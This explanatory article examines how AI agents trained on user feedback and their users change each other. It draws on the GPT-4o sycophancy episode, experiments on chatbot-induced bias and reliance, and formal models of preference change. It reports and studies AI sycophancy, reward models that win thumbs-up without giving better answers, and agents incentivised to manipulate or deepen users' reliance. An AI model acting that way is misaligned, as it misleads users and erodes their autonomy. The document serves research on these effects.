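# Mispredicted side effects of AI agents that learn from the people they interact with

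## What is a mispredicted side effect, and what is the human feedback loop?

A mispredicted side effect is a change that an AI system causes outside its task, and whose presence, size or direction its developers predicted incorrectly before release. The problem is worst for systems that affect the world only through people, such as chat assistants, tutors, companions and recommenders. Developers update these systems based on how people react, and using the systems also changes people. A test before release measures how current users react to the current system, but both may have changed a few months later.

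Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions; here the actions are mostly messages or recommendations. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action from what it has observed. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to increase this number. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy white paper, illustrates the terms with an imaginary video app. The action is the choice of the next video, the observations are the videos a user has watched or skipped, and the reward is total watch-time. The developers choose the reward and the algorithm looks for a policy that increases it, so nobody has to specify which videos suit which users.

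The running example is a hypothetical study assistant, a chat agent that helps students with homework. A student asks a question, the assistant replies, and the student may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every week the developers retrain the assistant to give more of the kinds of answer that got a thumbs-up. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes dialogue agents in these terms: the conversation so far is the state of the environment, the reply is the action, the user's response moves the conversation to its next state, and the thumbs supply the reward. The reward measures whether the student liked the answer, not whether she can do the next exercise alone.

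### From a broken vase to a false belief

A side effect is any change an agent causes that is not part of its task, whether or not people welcome it. Later work often returns to an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and no list of things to leave alone will be complete. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so the agent may disrupt them for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world often reflects what people want, but they granted that an agent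 need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

Earlier work had already used the term "side effects" for effects on people. *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing* (Jameson, 2009) compared intelligent software to a medicine, whose adverse effects may have no obvious relation to its benefits. People who hand a task over to a system get worse at it, and people who rely on recommendations may see a narrower range of things, because the system favours items like those they already know. These effects are not necessarily losses. Few people regret missing the messages their spam filter blocks, for example. The timing of side effects matters more for testing. Most of those Jameson analysed fade as users gain experience, but narrowing tends to grow, and a recommender may even broaden what a person sees at first. The analysis is conceptual and includes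 no measurements, but if it is right, a one-week trial could get the direction of an effect wrong, not only its size.

Beliefs are harder to observe than skills and tastes, which eventually show up in behaviour. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in the knowledge or beliefs of agents, human or machine, that the acting system's objective does not explicitly specify. The paper counts only true beliefs as knowledge, so a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, you still believe there is cake, but that belief is now false.

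Besides false beliefs, they list ignorance, as when a robot moves things and nobody knows where they are, and true beliefs that do harm. In their example of a harmful true belief, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob during a pandemic that the mall is open, and he goes and gets infected. The study assistant could cause all three kinds of harm. A fluent but wrong explanation leaves the student with a false belief about physics, and a fluent correct one may leave her with a false belief about how well she has understood it. A true remark that a topic will not be on the exam may end her interest in it.

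A false belief is harder for developers to see than a broken vase, because they see only what the student types and which button she presses. The standard reward functions of reinforcement learning, as Klassen and colleagues note, depend on the state of the environment and not on what anyone believes, so a false belief does not reduce the agent's reward until it affects something measured. It may never affect ratings, because a student who has just acquired a false belief does not know that it is false and may well press thumbs-up.

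Klassen and colleagues tested a partial remedy in a toy kitchen, where every step loses one point. A robot cooks a meal and leaves. Then a human comes in, who did not see what the robot did and cannot see into closed cupboards. When the robot was trained only on its own reward, it left all the utensils and dishes in one cupboard, because that was faster. A human who looked for the dishes in their old place lost 7 points searching, and one who would check only one cupboard never finished. When the robot's reward also counted how well the human could expect to do, given what the human had observed, the robot put everything back. It lost 4 points by doing so, and the human lost none.

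Another version of the robot took the human's success into account but assumed that the human could see everything. In a scenario with a wet floor, it had no reason to protect the warning sign, because it assumed nobody needed it. It knocked the sign over, and the human slipped. An agent whose reward includes a person's welfare can therefore still harm that person if it is wrong about what they know.

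The kitchen experiment leaves out most of what makes real users difficult. The experimenters wrote the possible human policies by hand, the human acts only after the robot has finished, and the analysis covers only the side effects of a fully trained policy. The human does not learn from meal to meal, and the robot does not retrain on the human's complaints. Klassen and colleagues describe better psychological models of belief as an open problem, since people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget.

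### Wrong goals, incomplete models and wrong forecasts

"Side effect" is a loose term, and it helps to ask where the error was.

The error may be in the goal. If the reward omits something that people care about, the harm persists, as Amodei and colleagues put it, even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data. For example, if the study assistant's reward counts thumbs-up ratings but not how much students learn, collecting more ratings will not fix it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that even when a system serves one person with well-defined, fixed preferences, rigidly optimising a slightly wrong specification can produce unacceptable results. The study assistant's case is harder because it serves many students whose preferences change.

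The error may instead be in the agent's model of the world. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot dirties a rug because its designers overlooked the rug when they built the model it plans with. This can happen even when the goal is good. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were right to avoid obstacles, but they lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles a bird into moving, which their developers later added.

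The error can also be in the developers' forecast. They tested the system, modelled it, or simply reasoned about what would happen after release, and something else happened. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a person lying on the floor. The problem emerged only once the same machine was in use in Asia, where the households were different.

A side effect is mispredicted only if the forecast about it was wrong. Suppose the developers of the study assistant know that a thumbs-up reward will favour full solutions over hints, measure how much less students practise, and release it anyway. The drop in practice is a side effect, and releasing the assistant may be a bad decision, but the developers predicted the effect correctly. If they instead expect students to become dependent on the assistant and the students do not, the forecast was wrong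 even though nobody was hurt.

In practice the errors occur together, because developers tend to test for what they already thought to include in the reward or the model. If skill is missing from the reward, it is probably missing from the test too. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because it flattered users.

### Three levels of feedback

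The households that use a vacuum cleaner are fixed in advance, so better testing could have sampled them. The study assistant, however, changes its users, and their reactions then change the assistant. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three levels of this kind of feedback.

In *control feedback*, the agent reacts to what it observes, but its policy stays the same. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Similarly, when the study assistant reads that a student got lost at the second step, it changes the conversation by replying with a simpler explanation. Each evening's homework contains dozens of these cycles, and an ordinary test conversation captures them reasonably well.

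*Behavioural feedback* changes the policy. A smart thermostat compares past temperatures with the target and adjusts how quickly it turns the furnace on. The study assistant's policy changes in the weekly retraining. If most students prefer short answers, everyone gets shorter answers after the next update, including students who have never rated anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety problems in agents, warns that updates driven by biased or noisy feedback can reinforce unsafe shortcuts, so that the measured reward keeps rising while the side effects grow.

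*Exogenous feedback*, or exo-feedback, is a change in a deployed system's surroundings that the system itself causes. In the white paper's example, a recommender that favours attention-grabbing videos gives video makers a reason to produce outrage and conspiracy content. With the study assistant, students might stop taking notes because they can always ask for an explanation, and teachers might respond by moving graded work into the classroom. The next term's questions and ratings would then come from students with different habits and assignments. Distribution shift is an older machine learning term for any difference between the data a system trained on and the data it later receives. Gilbert and colleagues explain in their discussion of dialogue agents that exo-feedback is narrower because it covers only shifts caused by the system's own interaction with its environment.

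What counts as exo-feedback depends on what the designers chose to model. Many recommenders score each recommendation by itself and treat incoming users as unaffected by earlier recommendations. A recommendation's later effects on the user are then left out of the system's formal description and come back as exo-feedback. The study assistant has the same design, since retraining credits each answer with its own thumbs-up and ignores how the answer affects the student over the next month.

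In principle, the designers could account for next month by giving the agent rich enough observations and a long enough planning horizon. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this can work in general, and call exo-feedback "fundamentally unavoidable in practice". It would also give the agent a reason to steer the student's future behaviour, because its reward would include that behaviour. According to the white paper, algorithms that do not plan around their effect on the user lack the capacity to plan manipulation over long horizons.

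### Two learners in one loop

In the *human feedback loop*, the agent changes people, their reactions change the agent, and the changed agent acts on them again. Even a careful test can fail to predict the loop's effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before release, the developers test two kinds of answer on a group of students. Hints get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and full solutions 70%. The developers forecast that the agent will drift slightly towards giving full solutions and that its approval rate will be just under 70%.

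After release, the assistant gives more solutions, and students practise less. Hints are less useful to students who are out of practice, so approval of hints falls to 50%. At the next retraining, the gap between approval of solutions and approval of hints is 20 points, up from 10 in the test, so the assistant is pushed harder towards solutions. Overall approval is still just under 70%, as forecast, so the ratings show no sign of trouble even though the students' habits have changed. An *induced shift* is a change in preferences, beliefs or habits that an agent's policy causes.

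The opposite can also happen. As exams approach, students notice that they cannot solve anything by themselves and begin to approve of hints, so the assistant shifts back toward giving them. The test before release gave 60% and 70% in both cases, so the developers could not have used it to predict which would happen.

They would need to know how students change, but the person is a *black box*, meaning that one can observe what goes in and what comes out but not the workings in between. The person is also learning, so those workings change. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) measured a small example of this. Participants reported a belief, received feedback from an AI and reported again, over runs of ten trials. The further the feedback was from their earlier belief, the higher the odds that they changed their report (an odds ratio of 3.79). The gap also predicted the direction and size of the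 change.

Neither people's confidence, nor their accuracy, nor the traits recorded in a survey beforehand significantly predicted who would not update. This null result calls for some caution, because ten trials are few for sorting people into types, and one of the study's statistical criteria can favour a "no update" label just because that model is the simplest. Still, the pattern makes individual reactions hard to forecast, since the average reaction was fairly regular but the measured traits did little to explain who departed from it.

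The other learner is the agent's learning system, which for the study assistant consists of the ratings, the retraining procedure and the engineers who decide what to release. The loop can close without a reinforcement learning algorithm. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "human-driven RL" for cases where a company revises its models by hand in response to results. Memory can also close the loop. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that someone who talks to a chatbot with memory is responding partly to a version of it that their own earlier behaviour helped create, so the chatbot at interaction 500 differs meaningfully from the one at interaction 10. They propose a research framework and report no new data. Weekly retraining has a further effect that they do not dwell on, which is that each student also uses an assistant shaped by thousands of other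 students' ratings.

Of the two learners, the student is harder to study. The assistant's neural network may be difficult to interpret, but its developers can freeze it, copy it, and rerun the same conversation many times with small variations. They can't return a student to an earlier state and try a different policy on her. They can randomly assign students to two versions of the assistant, but this gives the average effect, not the effect on each student. The average is harder to interpret if students in the two groups share answers or if both versions retrain on the same pool of ratings.

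## What happens to people and systems when the loop runs?

The best-documented case of people's reactions changing an agent is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Evidence that agents also change people comes from laboratory experiments, trials lasting weeks, and large collections of conversation logs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates the model. OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model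 behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model also did well in most of the checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each model before launch. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.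 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch the model after weighing the testers' unease against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

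OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

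Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o learned to score well on this predictor without giving better answers. He also cites researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with these ratings. In its account, OpenAI confirms the new ratings signal but mentions no such predictor. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and reported no comparison run without the signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

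OpenAI mispredicted the size of the change, expecting a fairly subtle update. It also wrongly expected that changes which looked good individually would look good together. Sycophancy was a known risk. Staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it, but the release process did not measure it. The A/B test may well have accurately measured whether users liked the model over a short period, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as a forecast of how the model would affect them.

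Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. If they were right, OpenAI mispredicted only the backlash. Lambert attributes the flattery to a simple error in training and evaluation, which fits the fact that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

The case shows users' ratings changing a model. Users also affected the model more slowly when engineers watched their reaction and then reversed the update by hand, which Gilbert and colleagues would call human-driven RL. The case does not show that the model changed its users, because the new version was in use for only a few days and OpenAI published no measurements of the same people before and after. The company did say that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but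 that habit may have changed for reasons unrelated to how any version of the model behaved.

### How people learn from a biased system

An experimenter has to control what an agent does to show that it changes people. Glickman and Sharot did this in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as more sad. The same network trained on correct labels was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias.

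The researchers suspected that noise in the human answers caused the amplification, and tested this with artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "more sad", the network learned the same bias. When the labels were random with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If labels are mostly noise, the bias is the only pattern the network can use to predict them. Thumbs-up ratings are noisy too, so a slight preference for flattery could grow in a similar way. However, this network classified faces and was not a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning.

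A new group of 50 people then worked alongside the biased network. They first practised alone, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. On each of the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They had learned the network's bias and applied it to each face before seeing the network's answer.

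When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people at the middle stage, the bias did not grow. Participants also deferred less to other people, changing their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the network. Much of this difference came from whether participants were told the answers were a person's or an AI's. Presenting the network as a person lowered the rate from 33% to 17%, and presenting a person's answers as an AI's raised it from 11% to 32%.

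The same kind of learning can also help people. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, with help from simple algorithms. An algorithm that exaggerated the percentage raised the average bias in people's own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, for which psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large). The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. If this holds for the study assistant, asking students how much it has affected them would miss much of the harm.

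A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

These results establish each step of a loop, but Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once, with different people at each end, and did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had biased. They describe a snowball effect, and further rounds might well produce one, but people also partly corrected themselves. The first 50 participants, who worked without any AI, answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and only 52% afterwards. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger over many rounds.

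Chatbots can also mislead people through their choice of true examples. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) starts from a mathematical argument about a perfectly rational learner. Normally the learner receives data *d* with probability *p*(*d* | true process). A sycophantic AI instead picks examples that fit the learner's current hypothesis *h\**, with probability *p*(*d* | *h\**). The learner, who takes the examples for ordinary evidence, becomes more confident with each one but gets no closer to the truth. Suppose a student tells the study assistant that heavy things fall faster, and it replies that a stone falls faster than a feather and a brick faster than a leaf. Both examples are true, but they make her more confident in her mistaken belief.

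The paper tested the argument by having people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified GPT chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to supply confirming evidence: people found the rule less often and were more confident. People did better with randomly chosen sequences that fitted the true rule, because some of these contradicted what they expected. Because the chatbot was sycophantic without a special prompt, the result is more relevant to real products than an experiment with a deliberately biased chatbot. But the experiment tested beliefs about an artificial rule, and people may check more carefully when mistakes have consequences for them.

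### Weeks and months with a chatbot

Laboratory sessions cannot show whether such changes last. The closest test of a sycophantic agent over time is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day, and the fourth had no chatbot. One chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone and format.

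People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They still preferred taking personal problems to friends and family over asking the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent with others, how understood they felt by others, or their intellectual humility.

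These effects are small and self-reported, and the researchers preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The study still bears on the loop, because people felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it kept no memory between conversations. Its instructions had not changed either, so the most likely explanation is that the users had changed.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to keep talking to. Of these, 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Retraining on such choices would move the assistant towards the style that lowered social satisfaction in the three-week trial. The two studies had different participants, and no chatbot in either study learned from its users.

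Evidence on how sycophantic advice affects conflicts is mixed. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI. In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The studies measured different things, so both results can be right, since someone might understand a friend's side and still feel no need to apologise.

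Other features of a chatbot seem to matter less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of these variations significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot agreed with its users, and Fang and colleagues did not, so the two results do not contradict each other.

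Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group. The trial did not randomise the amount of use, so this is limited evidence of harm. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether a month of use was better or worse than none.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. Nearly two-thirds of participants did not return for the second survey. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, a statistical method that models who drops out, and found consistent results when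 they left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. Because the study was observational, neither step rules out the possibility that people turned to a companion because their friendships were already fading.

The clearest benefit comes from Therabot, a treatment chatbot that learned from simulated therapy dialogues developed by a team including a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial with 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, prompted them to use it daily for four weeks, and left it available for another four. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that users had a clinically significant fall in symptoms and used Therabot on an average of 24 days of the month. Therabot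 was built to reduce symptoms, so this improvement is not a side effect, but it shows that weeks of conversation with a chatbot can go along with real, beneficial changes in people.

Ordinary assistants have less to show. Two other randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

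### What real conversations can and cannot show

Trials of a thousand people are too small to pick up harms that occur once in several thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They searched for signs that a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values, which they call *disempowerment potential*. Versions of Claude classified the conversations so no researcher had to read private chats. On a set that people had also rated, over 95% of the classifications were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

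Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as confirming that someone was the target of a conspiracy. Outright invention was much rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development.

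In most of these cases, the logs show a risk but not whether anything happened. However, Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and immediately regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who come to regret something often do not return to say so. But classification errors could make the figures too high. If a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even with no real cases. The researchers also warn against reading the rates as precise.

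Among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, as one would expect if people do not notice such beliefs. The share was much lower than average when there were signs that users had acted or made value judgements in ways that were not truly their own, and these signs often included open regret. A reward based on these ratings would therefore discourage some harms that users notice and encourage others that they do not.

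Such a reward does not necessarily determine the model's final behavior. Anthropic also uses preference models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer and then supply the reward. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude then produced 32 answers to each, and a standard preference model chose among them. The raw ratings had appeared to favor disempowering answers, but on these artificial prompts the preference model's choices neither substantially raised nor lowered the rate of such answers.

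In the same rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A running loop would produce roughly this pattern, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. Two new Claude models came out around June, but the rise took months, which does not fit a sudden effect of their release. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. The people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. Also, as assistants make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will give ratings because of them, so troubling conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones even if they are no more common overall.

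More logs of the same kind would not settle the question. Each record is a single conversation, so it does not show what the person believed a month earlier or did the following week. It also does not show how they would have responded to a different answer. Researchers could follow consenting users across many conversations to see how they change over time, and randomly assign them to different versions of the assistant to help identify what caused the changes.

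None of these studies measured a model and its users changing together over months. OpenAI saw its model change but did not measure its users over the same days. The trials measured users over several weeks but did not retrain the chatbots on their reactions. The Character.AI surveys cover about a year but record changes only in the users, not in the characters. Both the assistant and its users were changing while Anthropic collected its ratings, and the data cannot separate the two changes. For the study assistant, a direct test would follow two groups of students for a school year, one using an assistant retrained every week on that group's ratings and the other using a copy frozen at the start. Both groups would also need regular tests of what they can do without an assistant.

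## How can the loop be modelled with a theory of how people change?

The studies described so far did not follow an agent and its users while both were changing, but a model can represent both changes. The modeller gives the person an inner state, such as a taste, a belief or a degree of reliance, and a rule for how each message changes it, then calculates where the agent and the person end up. The accuracy of the result depends on the rule, and most of the rules below are assumptions supported by little or no data from people. Another approach, performative prediction, leaves out the inner state and models only how people's responses shift.

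### A decision process in which the person changes

The standard model of an agent that plans ahead is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has four parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩. *S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, and *R* gives the reward for each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over its *horizon*, the number of steps it plans for. Since *R* never changes, the study assistant earns the same reward in May as in September for the same reply in the same conversation, however much the student has changed.

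*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. Its *dynamic-reward MDP* has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R_θ*⟩. The parameter *θ* stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what the agent does, and Θ is the set of values *θ* can take. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R_θ*, and *T* now gives the joint probability of the next state and the next *θ*. A reply can therefore change both the conversation and the person who will judge the next reply.

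In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each one it shows him. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his old self. Bob would now want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best according to every *θ* the person could reach.

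One could make *θ* part of the state and get an ordinary MDP again, but someone would still have to decide which version of Bob should be the judge. The numbers aren't enough to decide this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same mathematics can also describe influence that looks desirable. If the system were introducing Bob to opera, for example, many people would be glad that it persisted.

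The model leaves *T*, the rule for how people change, unspecified. There is plenty of evidence that people's judgements change, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews much of it. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more than before, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They also favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate. Kanwal and Tran also argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and that these can conflict. For example, a student may want the solution tonight but also want to become an engineer. None of this evidence provides a formula for how a conversation with a chatbot changes *θ*.

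### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue as its user changes. They conclude that each one either risks influencing people in ways they may not want or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

Under *real-time reward*, the person judges each moment by the preferences they have at that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly follow this objective. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to convert Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection.

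*Final reward* lets the person at the end judge everything that came before. The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, because raters compare answers after reading them. The argument for final reward is that people often judge more wisely in hindsight. But it ignores all earlier objections, so the agent gains by converting Bob even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can be understood as an attempt to win over the person who makes the final judgement.

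*Initial reward* always uses the preferences the person had at the start. The agent gains nothing directly from changing what the person likes, but it may prevent them from changing for good reasons. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the agent will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts. It can also change people to serve their old wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. The agent makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is living that life.

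*Natural shifts reward* uses the judgements the person would have reached without the agent. This allows for ordinary growth, but not for helping people develop further than they would have on their own. Derek still becomes an unhappy poet, because his ambition would have lasted if the agent had left him alone.

*Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's judgement at each moment, but permits only policies under which the person develops exactly as they would have without the agent. In most of the examples, the only such policy is to do nothing.

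*Myopic reward* counts only the next step. This removes the incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but some influence raises reward immediately. For example, a one-step recommender chooses clickbait because it gets a click now, even though it loses the user's trust later. Short horizons also make an agent less capable.

*Privileged reward* requires someone to select one *θ* as the correct standard. The developers then have to defend a moral choice, and even a well-chosen *θ* can lead to the same result as Derek's ambition.

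The last objective, *ParetoUD*, permits only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, it requires a policy that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The two versions of Bob disagree so strongly that doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

Changing the horizon does not solve the problem. A longer horizon gives the agent time to influence people slowly and benefit from it, but also lets it take delayed harms into account, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. These examples are deliberately tiny, and they prove that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent's designers know every *θ* and how it changes, which is far more than anyone knows about a student. They argue that this assumption strengthens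 their conclusion, since the judgements conflict even with full knowledge.

### Reliance on the study assistant

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a model produces a mispredicted side effect. Let *x* be a student's reliance on the study assistant, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), starting at 0.1. The assistant has two possible actions:

- A full answer wins approval with probability 0.6 + 0.3*x* and then adds 0.1(1 − *x*) to *x*.
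- A hint wins approval with probability 0.7 − 0.4*x* and then subtracts 0.1*x* from *x*.

At *x* = 0.1, a hint gets approval with probability 0.66 and an answer with probability 0.63. An agent that optimises one step at a time therefore gives a hint, which lowers *x* to 0.09 and makes the next hint slightly more likely to get approval. The agent keeps giving hints, so *x* approaches 0 and the probability of approval approaches 0.7.

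A far-sighted agent accepts lower approval at first. Each answer closes a tenth of the remaining gap between *x* and 1. The more the student relies on the assistant, the more she likes full answers.

| Exchange | Reliance, hints only | Approval | Reliance, answers only | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.660 | 0.100 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.664 | 0.190 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.668 | 0.271 | 0.681 |
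| 4 | 0.073 | 0.671 | 0.344 | 0.703 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.685 | 0.651 | 0.795 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.995 | 0.898 |

Answers get more approval than hints from the third exchange onwards, and their total approval is higher after the fourth (2.671 against 2.662). An agent with a horizon of three exchanges therefore gives hints, and one with a horizon of four gives answers. With a long horizon, *x* approaches 1 and approval approaches 0.9. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for people with two possible cognitive states. If the average reward after influencing the person is higher than the best average without influence, a sufficiently long horizon makes influence optimal under real-time reward.

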